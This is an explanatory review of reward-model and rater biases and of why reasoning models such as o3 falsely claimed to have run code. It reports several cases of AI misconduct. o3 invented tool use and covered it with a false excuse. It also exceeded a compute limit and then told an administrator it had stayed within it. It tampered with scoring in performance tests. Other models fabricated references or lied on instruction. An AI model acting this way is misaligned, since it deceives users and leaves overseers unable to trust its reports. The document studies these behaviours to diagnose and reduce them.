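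Subtracting one average per question does not remove a bonus that only some answers get. A developer could instead subtract separate averages for answers with and without search. In the invented example with a bonus of 2, typical scores of 3 and 4 would both become 0. This removes the bonus, but it also removes the real advantage of the answer written with search. It makes a full allowance for tool access, like subtracting the average GPA at an applicant's college from her own. The adjusted scores measure how good each answer is for the tools available, so a reader should not necessarily prefer the answer with the higher score.

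Multiplying scores by an allowance for difficulty, by contrast, can change training. *Unlocking the Potential of Difficulty Prior in RL-based Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) criticizes the usual practice of giving every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0, however hard the problem. It proposes adjusting the reward for difficulty, which it estimates from how many of the model's own attempts are correct. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give a correct or a wrong answer, and β is 1. Doubling the reward for the correct answer then raises its probability under the best policy from 73% to 88%. However, this allowance relies on a measured success rate instead of a rater's guess, and wrong answers still earn nothing.

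### Correcting for strict raters

Researchers in educational testing have long used statistics to separate the quality of an essay from the strictness of its marker. One of their methods, the many-facet Rasch model, has recently reached AI evaluation. As Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters*, it treats a rating as a combination of separate influences:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

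P(k) is the probability that the rater gives a score of k. For AI outputs, θ is the quality of the output, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ is the extra difficulty of reaching k from the score below. Suppose θ is 2, δ is 0.5 and τ is 0. A rater of average severity (ρ = 0) is about 4.5 times as likely to give k as the score below it, and a stricter rater (ρ = 1) is about 1.6 times as likely.

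Difficulty here is a property of the rating criterion, not of the task or the tools. For example, it may be harder for a summary to get top marks for coverage than for clarity. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses δ in the same way in its study of people and language models that rate summaries.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the method to 6,312 ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected. Fifteen raters had scored summaries from 19 sources on four criteria. Most of the sources were language models, but some were people, and one was a program that copied the first three sentences of each article. T5 had the highest raw average among the language models. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked first and second, ahead of T5 and the summaries written by people.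 The raters who had scored one of these two models were unusually strict.

Correcting for how strict raters are can change which model looks best, but the new order is uncertain. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate Rasch model for each source of summaries because they could not estimate a single model that included the source as a factor. Separate models may have different zero points, and the researchers don't explain how they made the scores comparable. They call the work a proof of concept and did not train a reward model on the corrected scores. The correction would matter less for paired comparisons, because one rater is normally equally strict with both answers.

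Adding a term for tool access to the formula would not be enough to measure an allowance. Each output comes from a model with one set of tools, so if every rater adds 2 points for a missing search engine, the ratings are the same as if the output were 2 points better. The Rasch model's estimate of the output's quality would therefore include the bonus.

Sachdeva and Boudol measured how strictly nine language models rated hateful social media comments, while holding each comment's score fixed at a value taken from human ratings. Researchers could use a similar method to estimate a. One group of people would rate AI outputs without knowing which tools each model had, and their ratings would fix the quality of each output. A second group would rate the same outputs after learning about the tools. If the second group were more lenient only towards outputs from models without search, the difference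 would be an estimate of a. Raters would have to be able to check the outputs for themselves.

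## Reward models tested with the question removed

A reward model can reflect the conditions of a task only if its scores depend on the context given with an answer. That context is usually just the question, so researchers have tested how scores change when they remove or alter it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that some reward models for mathematics picked out correct solutions almost as well without the question. Reward models trained on people's preferences seem to use the question more than this result suggests, but they can also learn to rely on the answer alone.

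### Choosing mathematical solutions

Xu and colleagues tested four reward models, two from Skywork and two based on Llama 3.1. All four estimate whether a solution is correct. Such models are trained on labels that mark solutions or steps as right or wrong, not on people's preferences.

The researchers had a language model write several solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. They then repeated the selection after deleting the question, swapping it for one from another problem, or deleting half of the solution. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math), which range from school problems to olympiad questions.

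| Reward model | Solutions per problem | No selection | Full input | No question | Wrong question | First half of solution deleted | Second half deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| Skywork 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 | 66.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama, trained on final results | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama, trained on steps | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 30.8 | 29.7 |

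Two figures for Skywork 7B (64.5 and 65.5) are averages of the published benchmark scores, because the averages printed in the paper (64.7 and 64.5) don't match those scores.

Deleting the question lowered the Skywork models' scores by at most 0.4 points, but selection had gained them only 2 to 3 points. The Llama models had gained more, and the one trained on final results lost 3.0 of its 10.4-point gain, about as much as it lost when the researchers deleted half of the solution. These findings only partly support the conclusion of Xu and colleagues that the question matters little.

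Giving the reward models the wrong question did more harm than removing the question in all four cases, and it eliminated the benefit of selection for the Llama models. The reward models must have been using the question when they had it. They could probably manage without it because a mathematical solution tends to repeat the important numbers and explain what it is calculating, which lets a reader work out most of the question.

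Changes in individual scores fit this explanation. Xu and colleagues scored 32 solutions to each problem and found that deleting the question changed the scores least. Swapping questions changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones generally changed them most, particularly on GSM8K. When they cut parts of the solution instead, scores changed most if only the final answer remained. They graph these changes but don't give averages, so the exact sizes are unclear.

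Inferring from an answer that a model lacked a search engine is harder than inferring a missing question from its solution. "The bridge opened in 1864" could come from a model with or without web access. These four reward models were also not trained in a way that would teach them to allow for difficulty, since a correct solution is correct whatever tools produced it. Testing whether reward models learn such allowances requires models trained on preferences.

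### Predicting a choice from the answers alone

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, explain how a reward model trained on preferences could ignore the question. A rater compares two answers to the same question, and that pair usually appears nowhere else in the data. The training penalty falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the other's, even if neither score depends on the question.

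Suppose raters choose the longer answer in 80% of comparisons. A reward model that considers only length can reduce its average penalty from 0.69, the result of guessing, to 0.50. It would need the question only to explain the remaining choices. This problem is separate from the way an equal bonus to both answers cancels out, which happens even if the reward model uses the question fully.

To see whether this happens in practice, Mao and colleagues measured the gap between the scores that a reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, gave to chosen and rejected answers. When they replaced each question with random ones from the same dataset, the gaps stayed centred on their original values.

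This is weaker evidence of a fault than it first appears. If someone asks for a bread recipe and both answers are about a bridge, neither is useful, and a reward model can reasonably still score the better-written one higher. A better test would use questions that both answers could fit, but with a different answer being better for each question. The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) does this by having a language model rewrite a question so that a particular answer suits it best.

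Other experiments show that preference-trained reward models do respond to context, sometimes when they shouldn't. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added a user's suggested answer to questions that five reward models had got right. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time, so their scores depended on the question as well as the answer.

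*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested reward models trained on comparisons and others trained on individual ratings, replacing every question with a generic instruction such as "Please respond." With the real questions, each question's average reward correlated with its average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. With the generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The instruction was unlike the models' usual input, which may explain part of the fall, but the questions evidently helped the models give higher rewards to better sets of answers.

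The same researchers also removed this information by subtracting a typical score for each question, as Shen and colleagues did during training. This fully allows for the question's difficulty. They then kept the 30% of answers with the highest adjusted scores. For six reward models, these answers were 0.07 to 0.33 points less helpful, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those chosen by the original scores. A developer who wants the best answers for a training set may therefore do worse by allowing for difficulty in this way.

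### Separating the effect of the question

Mao and colleagues divide a reward into a part that depends on the question and a part that depends only on the answer. They do this for the gap in score between two answers, Δr(x), where x is the question. The answer-only part of the gap is the number g for which

average of logistic(Δr(x) − g) = 1/2

The average covers different questions and gives more weight to those more likely to have produced these two answers. The rest of the gap, Δr(x) − g, depends on the question.

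For example, suppose a reward model scores "8 December 1864" 3 points above "1864" when a user asks for the exact date, and 1 point below it when the user asks only for the year. If the two questions are equally likely, g is 1, because logistic(2) and logistic(−2) average 1/2. The reward model favours the full date by 1 point in general, and the question raises or lowers that margin by 2 points.

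The researchers use g, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, to decide which comparisons to train on first. If g is large, the reward model can already predict the rater's choice without the question. More training could strengthen this shortcut, so they leave the comparison for later. If g is small or negative, the model doesn't predict the rater's choice from the answers alone, so training on the comparison must either weaken a mistaken general preference or make the model use the question more.

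They tested the method with RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers in which one is known to be better. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 300,000 ordinary comparisons scored 82% with the method and 72% with standard training. In a smaller test with data where the longer answer won 80% of the time, the method raised accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%.

Another of their tests is closer to the case of a missing tool, because a single sentence determined which answer should win. The researchers took some questions, added a request for the longest or shortest possible response, and reversed the preferred answer to match. A reward model trained on both these comparisons and the originals scored 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% for one trained on the originals alone. The scores it gave depended mainly on the answers. Standard training may therefore fail to teach a reward model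 to use a plain statement in the context properly.

The new method brought the score back to 51.6%, but we can't tell whether that reward model had learned to use the added sentence. The method gave priority to the original comparisons, and RewardBench doesn't test whether a reward model responds correctly to these requests about length.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, address the same shortcut by training a separate program to reconstruct a representation of the question from the answer. They use the program's errors to adjust the training of the reward model, which raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. The method might not help reward models allow for tool access, because answers often show no sign of tools. They also found that safe refusals can look off-topic by this measure, so they switch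 off the adjustment when the chosen answer looks much less relevant than the rejected one. An honest "I can't look that up" might look off-topic too.

### Changing the words but not the meaning

The wording of a statement about tools could also affect how a reward model responds to it. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) made 28 kinds of changes to RewardBench that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing text, adding typing errors and putting extra quotation marks around questions and answers. All ten leading reward models they tested became less accurate, and some did worse than chance after certain changes.

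In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong solution puts it under a heading, so a reward model can pick the correct one by its format without reading the question. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%.

The researchers also trained three reward models: one in the standard way, one with paraphrased answers as extra data, and one with a penalty for giving different scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The table omits the second model because the extra data reduced the loss of accuracy less than the penalty did.

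| Type of question | Standard training: original | Standard training: altered | Paraphrase penalty: original | Paraphrase penalty: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty made the reward model less sensitive to changes in wording, including kinds of changes not used in training. The penalty also lowered accuracy on the original questions, and the standard model remained better on safety even after the wording changed.

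Some of the changes were deliberately misleading, such as labelling each line of correct code "bad", so these figures overstate the effect of ordinary rewording. With paraphrasing alone, the standard model dropped by 5 to 12 percentage points. Wu and colleagues also found that some changes drastically altered the scores but left the order of the answers mostly intact. Such changes could still affect a policy, because training uses the scores.

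### Lower scores for admitting doubt

A model that lacks a tool may say it is unsure, and reward models tend to give such answers lower scores. Fein and colleagues compared direct answers with the same answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Their questions covered general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

When both versions were wrong, the uncertain one should have scored higher because it was less misleading, but all five reward models favoured the direct one. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the researchers added the expression of doubt to the correct answer only. The models were therefore biased against expressed uncertainty, as were the workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, who found more errors in cautious writing.

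This makes it less likely that such reward models would give a model extra credit for admitting that it couldn't search. They might instead teach it to write "The bridge opened in 1864" without expressing doubt. But the added words gave no reason for the uncertainty, and a reward model might respond differently to a specific explanation. For instance, NVIDIA instructed its annotators to excuse old information if the response admitted its limits, and a reward model trained on their choices could learn to do the same.

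Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. They identified the pattern of internal activity that distinguished uncertain answers from direct ones and removed it before the models calculated a score. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, stayed at 70.1%. The altered models still favoured direct answers on questions they had originally ranked correctly, but favoured uncertain answers on questions they had ranked incorrectly.

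### Testing a reward model with a missing tool

None of these experiments gave a reward model context stating that a tool was missing. A researcher could test the effect by keeping a question and two answers the same and changing one line of context. The line could state that the assistant can search the web, state that it can't, or give an irrelevant detail, such as the language of its menus.

Only the gaps between answers' scores under the same line are meaningful, so the researcher should measure how much higher the full date scores than the year alone under each line, rather than compare one answer's score under two lines. Suppose the gap is 1.0 when the assistant can search, 0.9 with the irrelevant line and 0.2 when it can't search. Stating that the assistant can't search would then have reduced the gap by 0.7 more than the irrelevant line did.

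The reward model might penalize the missing day and month less, or it might give a full date from memory a lower score because the date could be wrong. Adding the confirmed opening date to the context every time would help separate these explanations. If the lead still shrank, the second explanation would be unlikely.

The researcher would need many questions and several wordings of each line, because reward models are sensitive to phrasing. It would also help to include an instruction that should clearly change the result, such as "Give only the year." If a reward model doesn't respond to that instruction, the fact that it also doesn't respond to a missing search engine is little evidence of how it treats tools.

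A reward model that uses context well might still show no effect of tool access if its training data never mentioned tools. A fuller test would train a reward model on comparisons that record which tools each model had, then try it on new questions. Some of those comparisons would have to be between a model that could search and one that couldn't, because an allowance made equally for both wouldn't change which answer is preferred.

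## A model that claimed to have run code without a code tool

Shortly before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, the research lab Transluce found that the model sometimes claimed to have run code when it had no tool to run it. Raters who can't see which tools a model had might encourage such claims, because a result that seems to come from a program looks better than an admission that the model ran no code. This may have happened with o3, but several other explanations also fit, and the published evidence does not establish the cause.

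### What Transluce found

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Transluce, 2025) describes tests in which the model had no code tool. The researchers first noticed false claims in their own conversations with the model. They then had another language model play the user in many more conversations, and searched the transcripts with software the lab had built for this. The model said, for instance, that it had run code on its own laptop. The researchers found 71 transcripts with this kind of claim.

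In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number. The model gave one and said it had tested it with Python code. The number wasn't prime, and when the user pointed this out, the model blamed a copying mistake instead of admitting that it hadn't run any code.

The 71 transcripts don't show how often ordinary users encountered such claims, because the researchers were looking for them and chose tasks that call for code. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a better idea of normal use. An automated monitor read o3's hidden reasoning in a sample of conversations chosen to resemble real traffic and flagged about 4.8% of responses as deceptive. That figure covers every kind of deception, so false claims about running code must have been rarer.

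Transluce also compared o3 with other OpenAI models and found that the false claims were more common among the reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and o3) than among GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Any explanation of o3's behaviour should account for that difference.

### Would raters reward the claim?

Transluce suggested that human feedback could be part of the cause. A rater who believes "I checked this with a Python script" may reward the claim. Similarly, the rater in the earlier example would, 77% of the time, pick an answer that falsely claimed a web search.

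The false claim keeps the rater from knowing that the model had no code tool, so she can't allow for it. She would learn this from an honest answer, but that answer may lose the comparison for the same reason.

OpenAI accepts the general principle, saying that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. But a grader can be a person, a reward model or a program, and OpenAI does not say which kind, if any, taught o3 to invent tool use. Search Arena's voters also provide some indirect support, since they favoured answers with more citations even when the citations were irrelevant.

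In an earlier experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge language models' answers to questions about a long passage and solutions to programming problems. People had between 3 and 10 minutes for each answer, and they judged answers from models before and after RLHF. After RLHF, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programming problems, although the models had not become better at either task.

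Critics who examined the paper's code argued on the forum LessWrong that serious bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they did not find evidence for the original claim. They did not dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, so their criticism weakens the experimental evidence more than the reasons to expect the effect.

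Even if the result holds, it has limited bearing on the o3 case. Wen and colleagues measured whether people could spot wrong answers, not whether models gave false accounts of how they had produced them. A false claim about using a tool can accompany a correct answer, and a rater couldn't detect it from the text even with unlimited time.

Transluce's own comparison makes it harder to explain the false claims by raters alone. OpenAI also used human feedback to train its GPT models, but they made fewer false claims than its reasoning models. Perhaps raters of the reasoning models saw more problems that they couldn't check, or the reasoning models were better at inventing a convincing method. If neither is true, something about how OpenAI trains or runs reasoning models must have contributed.

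### Rewards for correct answers

Reasoning models learn partly from programs that check their final answers. Suppose a program gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an admission that the model can't do the task. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, and an admission earns 0. If the program deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would earn −0.90 points on average, and the model would score higher by admitting that it couldn't answer.

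OpenAI's figures for o3 are what we would expect from a model that learned to guess. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, and reported the results in the models' system card. The last column shows right answers minus wrong ones. For the column before it, we assume that the models left all remaining questions unanswered.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Correct minus wrong |
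|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 31 |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 26 |

o3 knew more than o1 but was also far more willing to answer when it didn't know, so it would do worse on a test that penalised mistakes. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall and said that it needed more research to understand why.

However, a reward for correct answers does not directly favour a false account of the method. A program that checks only the number gives the same mark to "7,919" and "7,919, which I checked in Python", so it does not reward honesty about the method either. But human raters and reward models also read the claim about Python and can give credit for it.

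Writing out what a program would do, step by step, can help a model reach the right answer. If the model's reply describes this as running the code, training could indirectly reinforce that description along with the method.

### Tools that disappear

Transluce also suggests that the model learned to use tools in training and then had to work without them. OpenAI designed o3 to search the web and run Python while reasoning. In training conversations with a code tool, "I ran the code" would normally have been true. Without the tool, the model may have kept writing statements like this because they usually came next in training.

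Some Claude models have made mistakes that fit this explanation well. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier models often wrote a fake tool request followed by a fake result, as though a database or command line had responded. A model that had only learned to impress raters could have claimed in a sentence that it had run the code. Reproducing the format of tool output looks more like a habit from training with tools.

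This can't fully explain the false claims by OpenAI's models if, as Transluce found, o1 and o3-mini made them too. OpenAI presented built-in tool use as a feature of o3 and o4-mini, although it may have trained the earlier models with tools as well.

A model can also invent a result after recognising that it has no suitable tool. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* reports that OpenAI's researchers tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, by asking for a brownie recipe with online references. The model noted in its hidden reasoning that it couldn't access web addresses, but went ahead without telling the user. Habit alone doesn't explain this, because the model had already recognised that it lacked access. It may have been trying to satisfy a request that made it hard to refuse.

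### Reasoning that the model can no longer see

Transluce also pointed out that OpenAI's reasoning models lose their hidden reasoning between turns. When a user asks how the model found an answer, its context contains the answer but not the reasoning that led to it. The model could say that it doesn't know, but training may have given it little practice in doing so, and it instead makes up a plausible story about running a script on a laptop.

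This explains why the stories became more elaborate when users asked questions, and why reasoning models were worse than GPT models, which had no hidden reasoning to lose. It doesn't explain a false claim in the model's first reply, when all of its reasoning was still available.

The model's mention of a laptop probably came from human writing. Programmers often say online, truthfully, that they ran something on their own machine. A model trained to predict such text can produce the same sentence even if it was never rewarded for deceiving anyone. Later training could make this false claim more or less common.

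### How to separate the explanations

The most direct test of the rater explanation would be to train two copies of a model in the same way, but show the graders of only one copy a record of which tools the model had and how it used them. If only the other copy learned to claim tool use that never happened, the missing information would be the cause. The graders would need to know that false claims count against an answer, because otherwise they might ignore the record.

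Researchers could test the other explanations by changing one condition at a time:

- **Correct answers.** Train with a penalty for wrong answers and some credit for admitting failure. If guessing falls but false claims remain common in the answers that the model still gives, the reward for correct answers was not their main source.
- **Missing tools.** Compare a model trained with a code tool and one trained without it, then test both with no tool.
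- **Lost reasoning.** Keep the hidden reasoning between turns and see whether the model gives a more accurate account of its method. ARC Prize has already used software that preserves reasoning in this way, though for a different purpose.

OpenAI could also look at saved versions of o3 from different stages of training. If false claims were already common before any human feedback, they can't have started with raters, but a sharp rise during training on a reward model would suggest that raters were a cause. Even then, OpenAI would need to compare answers of equal correctness, because the rise might otherwise only show that the model was attempting more problems.

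Reading a model's reasoning may also help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning in which a model considers how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. If a model wrote that a grader couldn't tell whether it had a code tool, and then claimed to have used one, that would be strong evidence. The absence of such reasoning would prove little. A model can learn a rewarded habit without describing the reward, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

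Losing access to tools doesn't seem to explain all of o3's false reports, because o3 also misreported what it had done with tools it still had. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave it a task with a limit of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. According to OpenAI, o3 raised the limit to 500 and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the original one. But Apollo had strongly encouraged the model to pursue its goal, so the test doesn't show how it would behave in an ordinary conversation.

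The research organisation METR also caught o3 tampering with automatic scoring in 5 of 24 attempts at making a program run faster. In some cases, o3 made the program appear to take almost no time. No human rater was judging the results, so a tendency to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task can evidently appear even where people's preferences play no part. This makes it harder to blame raters for o3's false claims about code.

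### Removing the tool on purpose

Developers now test for this problem by giving a model tasks it can't complete and checking what it tells the user. OpenAI used three such tests for GPT-5. In one, every call to the web browser failed. In another, the model had to answer questions about a chart that OpenAI had removed. In the third, the model was given coding tasks that it couldn't finish because of an obstacle such as having no network access. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for similar tests of two later models. The table shows the percentage of responses that OpenAI counted as deceptive.

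| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken browser | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding task | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Missing image | 87% | 9% | – | – |
| Missing image, flexible answer format | – | – | 34.1% | 54% |
| Missing image, strict answer format | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |

All figures are for the versions of these models that reason before answering. The first two columns come from one system card and the last two from the other, and OpenAI may have changed the tests or the scoring between them. The missing-image results are the least comparable because, for GPT-5, OpenAI counted responses it classed as deceptive, whereas for the later models it describes checking whether the model attempted an answer at all.

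The improvement on the broken browser is large and seems to have lasted. But about one in eleven GPT-5.2 responses was still deceptive, even though the browser returned an error each time. A model that never had a browser gets no error message, so it might be more likely to pretend it had used one.

The wording of a request can discourage honesty. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 with missing images, it found that some prompts had strict rules for the answer, such as to output only an integer. A model can't obey that rule and also explain that there is no image, and GPT-5.2 tended to obey the rule and make up a number. A rater who checked only whether an answer followed the instructions would reward the made-up number over an honest explanation, because only the number has the right format.

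The increase on coding tasks is less worrying. When the task didn't match the code it had been given, GPT-5.2 often tried to write the whole missing program from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign because the model was making an honest attempt. The rates in the table therefore mix invented results with other kinds of failure.

Anthropic's test is closer to what Transluce did, because the model lacks the tool from the start. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes the test as 500 prompts that ask for something the model has no tool to do, such as running code, reading a file or searching a database. The score is the percentage of responses in which the model doesn't invent a tool or its output.

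| Model | No invented tool use |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.5% |

False claims about tools were not limited to o3 or to OpenAI's models. Opus 4.6 failed on nearly three-quarters of the prompts. More capable models are not necessarily more honest about their tools, since Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, did much better than either of the two older Opus models. Mythos Preview usually told the user it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

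These prompts are designed to cause the problem, so the failure rates are much higher than they would be in everyday use. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of responses in real traffic, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Those figures cover several behaviours, only one of which is lying about which tools the model had run or what they had returned.

More recent results are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When an application's developer instructs it to state something it knows to be false, it complies more often if it considers the lie fairly harmless. Progress on invented tool use may therefore not extend to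 other kinds of honesty.

### Giving credit for an admission

OpenAI changed what it rewarded when it trained GPT-5. It gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, including some with tools that were disabled or made to return errors, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish.

This is an allowance for tool access, since an answer of "I couldn't open the page" earns credit only because the browser was broken. OpenAI could judge this accurately because it had broken the browser itself. An ordinary rater comparing two answers would have to trust the model's claim.

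The fall from 61% to 11% on the broken browser suggests that the training worked, but GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, and OpenAI doesn't report results without this part of the training. The tests with the largest improvements also closely resemble the training tasks. AbstentionBench, a benchmark from outside OpenAI, tests whether models recognise questions that nobody could answer properly. GPT-5 declined to answer 53% of the questions it should have, only a little better than o3's 44%.

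The success of rewarding admissions also doesn't show what caused the false claims, because it should reduce them whether they came from raters, from programs that check answers or from habits learned with tools. In a separate study of ways to make models more honest, Anthropic got some of its best results by training on general examples that discourage deception. Developers may therefore be able to reduce false claims about tools without finding out what caused them.

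OpenAI has also trained a version of GPT-5 to confess when it has broken the rules. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports the results of five tests of invented information:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Invented something | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Invented nothing | 11% | 42.2% |

The model confessed to about 93% of its inventions, but about 22% of its confessions were false because it had invented nothing. A developer who rewarded every confession would therefore sometimes reward a false one. The method also depends on the model recognising its own mistake, so it would help less with a model that had lost its reasoning and no longer had any record of whether it ran the code.

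A grader can check the record of tool use instead of relying on the model's account, but she also has to check what the tool was used for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviours that the company tracks, and OpenAI had earlier found this behaviour in GPT-5.1. A grader who only confirmed that the model had used some tool would miss it. She would have to compare what the model told the user with what the tool did.
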